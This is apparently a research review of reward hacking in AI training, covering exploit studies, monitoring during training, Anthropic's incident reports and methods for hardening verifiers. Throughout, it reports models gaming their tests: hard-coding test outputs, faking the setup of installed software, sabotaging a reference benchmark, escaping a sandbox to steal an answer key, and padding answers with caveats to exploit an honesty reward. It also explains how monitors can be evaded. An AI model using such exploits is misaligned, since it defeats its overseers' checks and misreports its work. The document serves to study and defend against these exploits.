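All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, so $s_{\text{visible}}$ is close to 1 and the gap is close to $1-s_{\text{hidden}}$, the share of hidden tests failed. The result therefore shows mostly that models that are better at programming write programs with fewer faults. A program that failed every test would have a gap of zero, so the gap is meaningful only alongside the visible score.

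Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had built each feature separately. In one database, grouping and joining tables each worked alone, but a query that used both failed because the grouping code could not find the joined columns. The program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones.

On some tasks the agents lacked the ability to connect the features, and on others they had no reason to. Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set. The gap for a database task fell from 35 to 9 percentage points, so the agent could do the work once the score depended on it. For a C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, which suggests that the combinations were difficult. On several other tasks the gap barely changed.

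A broken program that passes all the visible tests reveals a reward error, even if the agent wrote it through incompetence rather than on purpose. Stronger models still ran into this error, but less often than weaker models, because they wrote fewer programs of that kind.

The same benchmark also contains an exploit that took considerable skill. On the C compiler task, the search using OpenAI's Codex had produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Another attempt ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program recognized each test program and printed the stored answer. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search kept it because only the visible score counted.

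Longer search did not close the gap, and the worst cases often grew worse. In an earlier version of the study, agents tried to speed up small GPU programs. The score measured each program alone, while the true aim was to train a whole model faster. The gap between success on the score and success on the aim widened from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. The search method had no consistent effect. A method that explores several branches gave Codex its best hidden scores but gave another agent, OpenCode, its largest gap.

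### Do the results conflict?

The comparisons vary different things, and few of them vary capability alone.

| Comparison | What differed | What stayed the same | Result for the stronger agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | network size | proxy and environment | lower true reward for 5 of 9 proxies |
| Yao and colleagues | model size | reward and model family | fewer hacks |
| Beigi and colleagues | training length | model and reward | more hacks after step 164 |
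| Zhao and colleagues, graphics programs | search length | models and scoring | wider gap |
| Thaman, two DeepSeek models | training after pretraining | architecture and pretraining | more exploits |
| Zhao and colleagues, all models | developer, size, training | tasks and tests | smaller gap |
| Anthropic | model generation | test tasks | two new exploits, lower rates elsewhere |

The most consistent finding is that results eventually get worse when the same model is optimized further against the same flawed score, as happened in Beigi and colleagues' training run, the graphics programs and Pan and colleagues' Riverraid agents. Model size had no consistent effect, even in the two studies that isolate it. Only the larger networks adopted the exploit in the average-speed proxy, but any model could use the one in the refusal reward from the beginning. Comparisons between finished models from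 different companies cannot isolate the effect of size, because those models also differ in what their developers trained them not to do. Deng and colleagues changed model size, the number of rollouts, the learning rate and the order of prompts one at a time, and a simulator fitted to one training recipe captured how each change shifted the onset of hacking. Most of the literature does not separate these factors.

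*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* states that the risks of reward hacking "scale directly with model capabilities". If this means that stronger agents hack more often, Yao and colleagues' results and the lower rates for Mythos Preview contradict it. The claim could also mean that a stronger agent's hack can do more damage, which the experiments described here hardly test.

A stronger agent can reach and exploit reward errors that a weaker one did not, so the absence of hacking in the weaker agent is only weak evidence that the stronger one won't hack. The merging car and the two exploits in Anthropic's tests show that this can happen. Whether hacking also becomes more common depends on whether the extra capability increases the reward from exploits more than the reward from doing the task as intended.

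That balance may shift against developers in practice, because they usually give a stronger model longer and harder tasks. In Thaman's tests, harder tasks produced exploits even in models that had used none before. Zhao and colleagues found that among the worst tenth of results, the gap widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program to be written.

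## Watching for exploits during a training run

Partway through training, a policy can start using an exploit that no earlier policy used, so developers look for exploits during the run. The simplest method is to read a sample of the latest rollouts. Often the sample contains no exploit, and the developers then have to decide how confident to be that the policy isn't using one.

### What a clean sample proves

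Suppose the cleaning robot's designers watch 1,000 randomly chosen videos of the initial policy, and none ends in the room with the stuck sensor. If a share $p$ of all episodes ends there, the chance that none of the 1,000 does is $(1-p)^{1000}$. This chance is about 5 percent when $p$ is 0.3 percent and lower when $p$ is higher, so 0.3 percent is the 95 percent upper bound on $p$. If none of $n$ videos ends there, the bound is roughly $3/n$.

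The robot's real exploit rate is 0.01 percent, so 1,000 videos would show no exploit 90 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the exploit at least once, the designers would have to watch about 30,000 videos, or 60 whole batches.

The bound also applies only to the policy that produced the videos, and training keeps changing that policy. If the odds of the exploit slightly more than double at each update, as in the idealised example, a policy that starts at the 0.3 percent bound would use the exploit in half of its episodes after about eight updates.

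Spreading the viewing over the run therefore helps. In the same example, designers who watch ten videos from every batch have a 53 percent chance of seeing the exploit by update 8, when 4 percent of episodes end in it. By update 10, when 15 percent do, the chance is 96 percent. Watching through update 10 takes about 110 videos, whereas 1,000 videos at the start would probably not have shown the exploit.

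These figures assume that the viewers recognize every exploit they see. If they miss half, 1,000 apparently clean videos rule out only rates above 0.6 percent.

Large runs produce far more rollouts than people can read, so developers use other models as monitors. Suppose a monitor flags 90 percent of episodes that contain an exploit and 1 percent of those that don't. If 100 of a million episodes from the robot's initial policy contain an exploit, the monitor would flag 90 of them and about 10,000 of the other episodes. Fewer than one in 100 flagged episodes would contain an exploit.

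Developers do encounter rates this low. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) investigates four cases in which the company's models broke into real computer systems during tests. For the assessment, Anthropic searched its training records for episodes in which a model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that the website or application was only simulated. About 0.025 percent of Claude Mythos 5's training episodes fit this description, so a random sample of 1,000 episodes would have missed the behaviour 78 percent of the time.

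Most of the episodes came from one kind of task, in which the model operates a computer through its screen. Flaws in some of these tasks had made the intended solution unavailable, and the model tried alternatives such as inventing data or guessing large numbers of passwords. Within the affected groups of tasks, the rate fell from about 0.65 percent early in training to 0.14 percent late in training. A sample of 1,000 early episodes from those groups would almost certainly have contained several examples, so sampling each kind of task separately can reveal behaviour that a sample of the whole run misses. The falling rate suggests that the reward did not favour this behaviour overall, so it illustrates rare behaviour rather than a successful exploit. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of these tasks, mostly because of its regular monitoring.

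Reading every transcript avoids the sampling problem, but a reviewer can still fail to recognize an exploit. Anthropic's first scan for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. It missed the fourth because it had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. A second scan covered 481 million transcripts, including training episodes, and picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed these and found no further incidents of similar severity. Anthropic admits that, until it investigated the incidents, it had not closely tracked the biased reasoning behind them or measured it across training runs.

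### Estimating a rate too small to see

If developers could measure an exploit's probability while it was still tiny, they could compare it with the number of planned rollouts and judge whether the policy was likely to reach the exploit. EleutherAI tried to do this with importance sampling, which produces rare cases far more often than they would naturally occur and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling.

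The method used here assumes that a model usually reasons its way towards an exploit before using it. Write $y$ for the opening words of the model's reasoning, $p(y)$ for their probability under the model, and $q(y)$ for their probability under a second model, called the donor, that supplies the openings. Let $E$ be 1 if the model continues from the opening to an exploit and 0 otherwise. Then

$$P(\text{exploit})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,E\right]$$

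Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of starting with a certain opening, which leads to an exploit half the time. Ordinary sampling would need about two million attempts to produce one such exploit. If the donor writes the same opening one time in ten, about 20 attempts are enough. Each exploit found this way gets a weight of $10^{-6}/0.1 = 10^{-5}$, so the weighted average over all attempts still comes out at the correct rate of 1 in two million.

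The estimate is too low if the model mostly reaches the exploit by a route the donor doesn't take. For example, if another opening leads to exploits in 1 of 10,000 attempts but the donor never writes it, the estimate will still be about 1 in 2 million, 200 times too low.

EleutherAI obtained its openings as follows:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on programming problems paired with exploits, with no reasoning in between. This copy is the donor.
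2. Let the donor reason about each problem, and keep the first words of its reasoning from attempts that ended in an exploit.
3. Have the original model continue from these openings.
4. Weight each resulting exploit by the ratio in the formula.

Because the donor is a copy of the model and its fine-tuning included no reasoning, its openings should still have high probability under the original model. At the start of training, a typical five-word opening from the donor was far more probable under the original than one written by Claude or by a donor from another model family.

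The researchers tested the method on GPT-OSS 20B. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach it one set of exploits, then tracked how often it used exploits of other types. To check the estimates, they also measured the exploit rate directly, with up to 64 attempts at each problem.

| Training step | Estimated rate | Measured rate | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% | about 100,000 times too low |
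| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% | 60 times too low |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% | 90,000 times too low |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% | 35 times too low |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% | 5.5 times too low |
| 76 | 140% | 35% | 4 times too high |
| 228 | 110% | 61% | 1.8 times too high |

Early in training, the estimates were roughly two to five orders of magnitude too low, and underestimates are the dangerous kind of error. For a run of 100,000 answers, the first estimate gives 0.0003 expected exploits, while the measured rate gives about 29. The measured rate is uncertain because it is based on two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. The estimates came close to the measured rates only once exploits were common enough to count directly.

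EleutherAI traced the failure to how early exploits arise. The researchers searched the model's reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". The reasoning contained no such word in three of the four exploits they examined from step 6, 62.5 percent of the 56 from step 15, and only 17 percent of the 192 from step 44. The early exploits looked accidental, since ordinary reasoning happened to produce code that passed a faulty check. The donor's openings were about exploiting the check from the first words, so they did not cover the way most early exploits arose.

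The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. The researchers tried to predict which exploit types would ever exceed a rate of 10 percent, using only the first two or three checkpoints (saved copies of the model). Six of the 16 cases later passed this threshold, and the estimate for each of those six had a steeper trend than the estimate for any of the other ten.

But this prediction task was easy. Of the ten cases that stayed below the threshold, eight came from models that EleutherAI had trained on unrelated data and only two from the exploit-trained model, so the method mainly had to distinguish a model that was learning to exploit from models that were not. EleutherAI also used supervised fine-tuning, partly because it gave a more predictable learning curve. This removed the uncertainty about whether the model would discover the exploits, because the researchers put them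 in the dataset. A reinforcement learner may never find an exploit, or may find one of a type that nobody thought to include. EleutherAI says the method still needs testing in real reinforcement learning runs.

### Signs that come before the hacking

Beigi and colleagues monitored what a model could work out about its tests, looking for a warning before it began hacking them often. They regularly asked it whether solutions were correct, whether the tests would accept them and how to exploit the tests, and built a warning score from its answers.

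Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The score covers only solutions that pass the incomplete tests but fail the complete ones. It is the share of these solutions for which all three answers earned at least 4.

The score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before the onset of hacking. It also added information to the current hacking rate. Beigi and colleagues grouped 200 checkpoints from before that point by both measures and looked at the hacking rate 20 steps later:

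| Hacking rate now | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| In between | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A model that hardly hacked but had a high score later hacked more than a model that had a low score but was already hacking in 15 to 30 percent of rollouts. A developer who watched only the hacking rate would have worried more about the second model.

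Reading the model's reasoning gave less warning than asking it questions. In about a third of the cases where the model could describe an exploit when asked, its reasoning during training had not mentioned one. When Beigi and colleagues showed the model solutions that were hacks, it defended 82 percent of them as correct at step 40. By step 200 it defended only 14 percent and acknowledged that 74 percent were wrong. This fits EleutherAI's finding that early exploits look accidental. A monitor that searches for stated intentions to cheat may therefore miss the first exploits, when there are still few for training to reinforce. A second set of tests could catch them regardless of what the model wrote.

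The score is hard to use in practice, mainly because it requires solutions already known to pass the incomplete tests and fail the complete ones. Developers who have complete tests could use them to count hacks directly, or could train on them in the first place. The method would be most useful if a score built on known exploits also gave warning of unknown ones. Some evidence suggests this is possible, since a related measure taken from the model's internal activity still worked on types of exploit that the researchers left out when they built it.

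The score also measures what a model can work out, not what it will do. When Beigi and colleagues switched to the complete tests, their model almost stopped hacking, but its score stayed near 0.73. Among the models they trained, an 8-billion-parameter Llama had the highest score, 0.82, yet it hacked less than other models tuned to follow instructions. A threshold that works for one model may therefore give false alarms for another.

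The forecasts come from programming tasks with three planted loopholes. The researchers call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, though they report the same order of events for nearby values. Checkpoints from one run resemble one another, so 200 of them are much weaker evidence than 200 separate runs.

### Anthropic's record of late discoveries

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes how the company found and repaired reward errors in its own training runs. Anthropic wrote this account after the break-ins, when it had an interest in showing that it took the problem seriously.

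In the earliest case, Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack rewards until late in training. The company then began building tools to monitor what its models learned during reinforcement learning. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the Claude 4 models were the first whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training.

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of the reinforcement learning run for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had learned to write notes to "the reviewer" on tasks whose prompts mentioned one, and the habit had spread to its code comments and replies on other tasks. It also kept adding excessive disclaimers and caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits and changed the environments to keep it from learning them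 again.

Going back to an earlier version of the policy can be better than repairing the reward and continuing, because a learned exploit fades slowly, as it did after the robot's sensor was repaired. But going back discards anything useful the policy has learned since then, and it requires developers to know roughly when the exploit began.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing flawed training environments faster than it could filter or fix them. Automated tools reviewed every environment before and during training, but a person had to decide on each flag. In April, the company froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. Staff rebuilt the software and the review process, and every repaired environment had to pass review again before returning to training.

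During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its production mix, which shows that many environments with problems had remained in use despite earlier automated reviews. The flags also covered broken tasks and faulty configurations, so the figure does not measure how many reward functions had exploitable errors or how often a policy had found them.

Some environments stayed in training after a monitor correctly flagged them, because human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. If most flags are wrong, as in the robot example, reviewers may come to expect false alarms, so a more accurate monitor could help as much as stricter criteria. The monitors missed other flawed environments.

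To find out what happens when such flaws stay in place, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 real environments that Anthropic knew to be hackable, as described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. The model learned to hack them. In simulated security tests, it also broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other systems to steal an answer key, which it had never done before this training. Qi and colleagues consider this a plausible picture of a training run without Anthropic's precautions. But all 80 environments were hackable, compared with a much smaller share of the production mix, so the experiment probably overstates what ordinary neglect would produce.

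Anthropic says its work on training environments has made severe misbehaviour less likely in its released models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, citing TechCrunch, reports that an outside company, Gray Swan, measured reward hacking in finished models across 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. These results are consistent with Anthropic's claim but cannot confirm it, because the models differ in many ways besides the quality of their training environments.

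### Penalizing or discarding flagged rollouts

Developers can use a monitor's flags to adjust training as well as to alert people. They can lower the reward of flagged rollouts or leave those rollouts out of the update. The monitor's mistakes affect these two methods differently.

Suppose a monitor recognizes a share $q$ of the robot's visits to the stuck sensor and changes their reward from 20 to 0. The exploit then earns $20(1-q)$ points on average, compared with 5 for ordinary cleaning, so training discourages it only if $q$ is above 75 percent. With $q$ at 70 percent, the exploit still earns 6 points on average and still spreads, but in the idealised example it takes about 184 updates, rather than 12, to reach half of all episodes.

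A harsher penalty can make up for a weaker monitor. If a flagged episode earns −20 points, the monitor needs to recognize only 37.5 percent of exploits. But false alarms then do more harm. If the monitor wrongly flags 5 percent of ordinary episodes, their average reward falls from 5 to 3.75. If most of these false alarms occur with one good cleaning method, the robot will learn to avoid that method.

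Discarding flagged episodes does less harm when the monitor is wrong, because a false alarm only wastes an episode. But the exploits that the monitor misses still earn 20 points, and the data contains no penalty for them. A monitor that recognizes 90 percent of exploits slows the exploit's early growth by a factor of about ten but doesn't reverse it. If the exploit reaches 90 percent of episodes, nearly half of the episodes left after discarding are exploits.

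Both methods also favour exploits that the monitor cannot detect. If the monitor misses the robot whenever it stops in a dark corner, only visits that end there keep their 20 points, and training makes them more common. The monitor is then part of the proxy reward, and it has hidden errors too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes this as a basic adversarial tension in monitoring during training. When Anthropic added a monitor for attempts to escape from its higher-risk training environments, it modified the monitor to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

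Another approach is to accept that some hacking will occur and try to limit what else the model learns from it. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model in the training prompt that the exploit is acceptable, so that using it does not also teach the model to ignore instructions. Qi and colleagues recommend this method alongside searching for flaws and monitoring transcripts. Inoculation prompting does not repair the reward, and mentioning an exploit in the prompt can help the policy find it, as Golechha and colleagues' experiments showed.

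### Repairing what the policy has found

Repairs create a third feedback loop, in addition to those through the policy's training data and the reward model. Developers learn which errors to fix from the policy's exploits. The next policy then trains on a reward function that still contains the errors nobody has found, along with any that the repairs introduced.

Beigi and colleagues tested what happens when a repair is incomplete. At about step 180, when 40 percent of rollouts were hacks, they copied their model and continued training the copies under different rewards. For three of the copies, they closed two of the three loopholes, leaving a different one open each time. After 60 steps, the hacking had shifted to the open loophole, and hacks that used it made up 49, 54 or 61 percent of rollouts, depending on the loophole. The model became better at describing that exploit 12 to 17 steps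 before it began using it more.

A fall in the number of exploits that developers find over several rounds of repair can also give a false impression of progress. Suppose a reward function has 100 errors. A policy reaches ten of them once per 1,000 episodes each, and the other 90 once per million episodes each. The developers inspect 10,000 episodes, find about 11 errors and repair them. They train a similar policy, inspect another 10,000 episodes and find about one. The number they find has fallen by more than 90 percent, but about 88 of the 100 errors remain.

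If a stronger policy then reaches each remaining error 100 times as often, the next 10,000 episodes will reveal about 56 of them. The previous round looked clean because the developers had already removed the errors that the old policy could easily find, so it gave accurate information about that policy but little about the reward function.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes fixing exploits one at a time as an unsustainable game of "whack-a-mole". It favours monitors that do not depend on a list of known exploits. One such monitor flags outputs whose internal representations in the reward model are far from those of its training data. This could detect unknown exploits, but unfamiliar outputs can also be good, so somebody would still have to judge the flagged ones.

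## Looking for reward errors before the policy reaches them

A monitor can examine only what the policy has already done. To find the stuck sensor before the robot reaches it, the designers need information from outside the robot's rewards, such as a technician's test.

### Why rewards cannot expose their own errors

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, state this problem mathematically. In their model, each situation $s$ has a true reward $R^{*}(s)$, and a corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

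$$R(s)=C_s\big(R^{*}(s)\big)$$

All rewards lie between 0 and 1. $C_s$ leaves the true reward unchanged where the sensor works, but always returns 1 where it is stuck. The same function can describe a programming mistake or a supervisor's misjudgement. The agent knows neither $R^{*}$ nor $C$.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" judges an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy for that environment would. The paper's "no free lunch" theorem assumes that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Under that assumption, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

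A building with two rooms shows where the half comes from. Suppose the office is worth 1 point per step and the corridor 0 in one possible world, and the values are swapped in another. The corruption functions can make the observed rewards identical in both worlds, so the robot behaves the same way in both. If it spends a share $x$ of its time in the office, it loses $1-x$ points per step in the first world and $x$ in the second. The larger of these losses is at least 1/2, which is half the worst possible loss of 1.

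Everitt and colleagues point out that the theorem is unsurprising, because an unrestricted corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. They therefore assume that the designers have made sure certain situations are free of corruption, and that at most $q$ of the others are corrupt. Assuming instead that every error is small would exclude cases like the boat race, where the errors are large. Everitt and colleagues also assume an easy environment, in which the agent can get from any situation to any other, can stay in any of them, and has plenty with high true reward to choose from.

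Two idealized agents can still do almost as badly as possible. The first maximizes the observed reward, so it settles in a corrupt situation if the observed reward is highest there. The second uses the observed reward only as evidence and maximizes its estimate of the true reward, but it has no data that would distinguish a corrupt situation from a good one. It ends up preferring whichever observed value seems the best sign of high true reward, and that value may occur in a corrupt situation.

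A developer who has only the reward log is in the same position as the second agent.

### Reports from another room

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a situation only by being in it, so if a corrupt reward is too high, the agent receives no other information that would expose the error. Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative called decoupled feedback, in which the agent can also receive information about the rewards of other situations.

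Their two-situation example can be applied to the office and the corridor. Rewards are 0 or 1, and the robot knows that at most one of the rooms corrupts the information it receives there. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it observes a reward of 0 in the office and 1 in the corridor. With decoupled feedback, it gets a report in each room that covers both rooms, and both reports give 0 for the office and 1 for the corridor.

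| Feedback | Received in the office | Received in the corridor | Possible true rewards (office, corridor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | office 0 | corridor 1 | (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | office 0, corridor 1 | office 0, corridor 1 | (0, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, the corridor may be worthless and its sensor faulty, or the office may be valuable and its sensor faulty. With decoupled feedback, any answer other than (0, 1) would mean that both reports are wrong, which the robot can rule out.

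It helped that the reports agreed. If they had disagreed about the corridor, the robot could not have told which one was wrong. A third report would have let it decide by majority vote. In general, Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true rewards if, for every situation, either a place known to be reliable or more than $2q$ places supply information about it. At most $q$ of those places can be wrong, so most of the reports are correct. Regret per step then falls to zero in the long run for the agent that maximizes estimated true reward.

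Careful human evaluations can meet this condition if the robot receives them in the laboratory, where nothing interferes with them. Watching what a person does is less reliable, because their choice shows only which of the nearby options they prefer. The majority vote fails if the reports share an error. Everitt and colleagues designed the condition for faulty perception, which depends on where the agent is, and acknowledge that systematic misjudgements by supervisors need different assumptions.

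They also propose a fallback for agents with no outside information. A quantilising agent picks at random among all the situations whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of going to the one with the highest observed reward. In a grid of 25 tiles, several goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. An ordinary learner averaged 0.92 in observed reward and 0.009 in true reward. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 averaged 0.915 in observed reward and 0.765 in true reward, though its results varied a lot between runs.

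This works when good options are common and score nearly as high as the corrupt ones. It would not help much with the cleaning robot, whose ordinary episodes earn 5 points. With a threshold above 5, only episodes with the stuck sensor qualify, and with a lower one the robot no longer distinguishes good cleaning from mediocre cleaning.

### Asking people about imagined behaviour

A learned reward model, unlike a stuck sensor, can be corrected with a few well-chosen human judgements. The difficulty is choosing what to show people before the policy has produced it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, generate the examples with a world model, which is a model that predicts what the environment will do next. Their method, called ReQueST, works as follows:

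1. Record random behaviour in the environment and train the world model on it.
2. Use the world model to construct an imagined episode that would be informative to judge.
3. Ask a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Retrain the reward model, which is an ensemble of several networks, on all the labels so far.
5. Repeat from the second step until the person is satisfied with the reward model, and only then let an agent act on it.

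The imagined episode is the solution of

$$\tau_{\text{query}}=\arg\max_{\tau}\; J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the episode under the world model and $J(\tau)$ measures how informative it is. A high $\lambda$ keeps the episode realistic. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of $J$ in turn. One favours episodes on which the networks in the ensemble disagree, and another favours episodes unlike those already labelled. A third looks for the lowest predicted reward, which supplies examples of danger. The remaining one looks for the highest predicted reward, and this is the search for exploits: if the reward model overrates something, optimization will tend to find it, and a person can mark it down before any agent has tried it.

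In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal area on a map and avoid a trap. It started far from the trap during training but close to it in the test. A program that knew the true reward stood in for the human judge. With ReQueST, the reward model recognized all the unsafe positions, and the resulting agent never entered the trap. Two other methods, one adapted from Christiano and colleagues' work, used labels only on behaviour in the training environment. Their reward models recognized none of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time.

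In the same experiment, the first demonstrations passed through neutral positions in the lower left of the map and ended in the goal area, above and to the right. The reward model wrongly extrapolated that going further up and to the right was better still, so the first reward-maximizing queries landed in the far corner. The simulated judge labelled them neutral, which corrected the error, and later queries moved to the goal.

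Reddy and colleagues also tested the method on handwritten digits and a car-racing game, and report that it achieved at least twice the final performance of the comparison methods. In the racing game, the queries with the lowest predicted reward mattered most, because cars seldom leave the road in ordinary training data.

But these results are limited evidence that a world model can reveal unvisited dangers. In two of the tasks, the researchers supplied knowledge of the unvisited region. On the map, they wrote the rules of movement themselves, and a query could place the agent anywhere in a single step. In the digit task, the learner's training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4, but the image generator had trained on all ten. The racing game did use a model learned from recordings, but freely optimized queries were incomprehensible, so the researchers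 started each query from a real recorded situation and kept it to transitions that the model predicted. The game's training and test environments were also the same.

If the cleaning robot's world model is trained on random driving that almost never reaches a certain storeroom, the model may be unable to simulate that storeroom. The gap in coverage is then in the world model instead of the reward model. A floor plan or photographs would help by adding information that the robot did not have to collect. Reddy and colleagues name the need for a good world model as the method's main practical limitation. They add that people may be unable to judge long and complicated behaviour, such as the running of a public transport system.

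The method can also be a disadvantage when the policy stays in familiar states. When Reddy and colleagues tested the map and digit tasks without changing the environment, labels on real behaviour worked as well as labels on imagined behaviour, or better.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward function usually has particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent treat the written reward as evidence about those situations only. Its central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce truly good behaviour in the environment they are designing for.

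Suppose the reward of a route is a weighted sum of what it contains, such as the number of grass, dirt and target squares. Write $\tilde w$ for the weights that the designer wrote, $\tilde M$ for the environment the designer considered, and $\tilde\phi$ for the average counts that a robot following $\tilde w$ would produce there. The probability that the true weights are $w$ is then

$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

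where $P(w)$ is the probability before seeing the written reward, and $\beta$ expresses how good the designer is at the job. The term $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over all the rewards that the designer could have written, so a set of weights gets no credit for making everything look good.

Now suppose the designer considered only grass, dirt and targets, and the robot later encounters lava. The lava count in $\tilde M$ is zero whatever reward the robot follows, so the lava weight drops out of both the numerator and $\tilde Z(w)$. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from the written reward, even if that reward gives lava an explicit weight of 0. If the robot thought beforehand that lava's weight could be anything from −20 to 20, it should still think so.

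To act on this uncertainty, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot draw a sample of possible rewards and plan for the worst of them. Averaging over the possible weights would give lava a value of 0 again. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step, and a 6-step route crosses one square of lava while a 10-step detour avoids it. Under the written reward, the short route scores 4 points higher. In the worst case, it scores −26 and the detour −10, so the robot takes the detour.

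"Inverse Reward Design" tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps also had 5 percent lava. In another version, two sets of sensors agreed about every kind of terrain during training, but lava looked like a target to one set and like grass to the other. The robot went to the targets on which both agreed. When it had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, it reliably avoided lava, unlike a robot that took the written reward literally. It also did better than the literal robot when it had only 50 raw measurements per square and no indicator for lava. The task became much harder when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because some of the lava then counted as a target.

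The robot is cautious about anything new, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. An occupancy penalty similarly discourages useful new behaviour along with exploits. They suggest asking the designer follow-up questions where the uncertainty matters. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) instead reduces the uncertainty by having the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combining these as independent evidence about one true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the true reward need not be among those the designer could have written, but the agent must still start with a set of possible rewards it can reason about.

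The inference can go badly wrong when the error is inside the training environment. The room with the stuck sensor is part of the building for which the designers wrote the reward. A robot that maximizes the reward there goes to that room, so $\tilde\phi$ describes a robot that sits beside the stuck sensor, and the formula treats this as what the designers wanted. To avoid the mistake, they would have to define $\tilde M$ as only the rooms they had checked. The method therefore protects against forgotten situations only if somebody can identify which situations the designers considered.

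### Sending other models to look for exploits

Tasks for language models usually run in software that developers can copy and reset, so developers can search for reward errors more directly by telling a model to cheat and seeing what works. In EleutherAI's experiments, some models found many more exploits when told to look for them, which suggests why this helps. The model told to cheat follows a policy whose occupancy distribution deliberately differs from that of the policy in training. Someone still has to decide, without relying on the reward, whether a high-scoring attempt was an exploit or a real solution.

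In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked for reward errors in 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks. In these tasks, a model works at a computer's command line, and a program called a verifier checks the result and gives the score. The researchers gave three leading models each task description and told them to pass without doing the work. Another model judged the passing attempts. The models found exploits in 323 tasks, or 16 percent. One task, setting up a virtual display with three screen resolutions, could be exploited in three ways, and closing one would have left the other two open. The models installed empty packages with the right names, ran a dummy process, or replaced the program that reports the resolutions with one that printed the expected lines.

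Zhong and colleagues therefore repeat the search after every repair. A "hacker" model looks for an exploit, a "fixer" model changes the verifier to block it, and a "solver" model attempts the task honestly to check that real solutions still pass. The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out.

The hacker can read the verifier's code, which the policy in training normally cannot. This partly makes up for using a weak model. In one task, the score was the running time of a reference program divided by that of the submission. Hackers with access to the code twice discovered that they could slow down the reference, and one reported a speed-up of 93,862 times. Hackers without access did not find this trick in any of 49 attempts, although it did not require reading the code.

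In the GPU programming tasks of KernelBench, the loop reduced the success of publicly reported exploits from 62 percent to zero. This result is narrow because all the tasks share one verifier and the final evaluation focused on a single task. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, whose verifiers differ, success with known exploits fell only from 50 to 39 percent. After the repairs, the success of a stronger model attacking without hints fell from 39 to 17 percent.

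*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the method. This version first moves the verifier into a separate environment that the agent cannot modify, and copies over only the files the verifier needs to grade. Each repair must then pass three checks. A reviewer model must confirm that the repair has not changed the task, all known honest solutions must still pass, and a fresh solver must succeed without hints. The researchers ran the loop with GPT-5.6-Luna on 102 Terminal Bench tasks and tested the results with stronger models. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5.

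| Version of the tasks | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks without hints | Attacks with known exploits as hints | Attacks with the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate verifier | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After the loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

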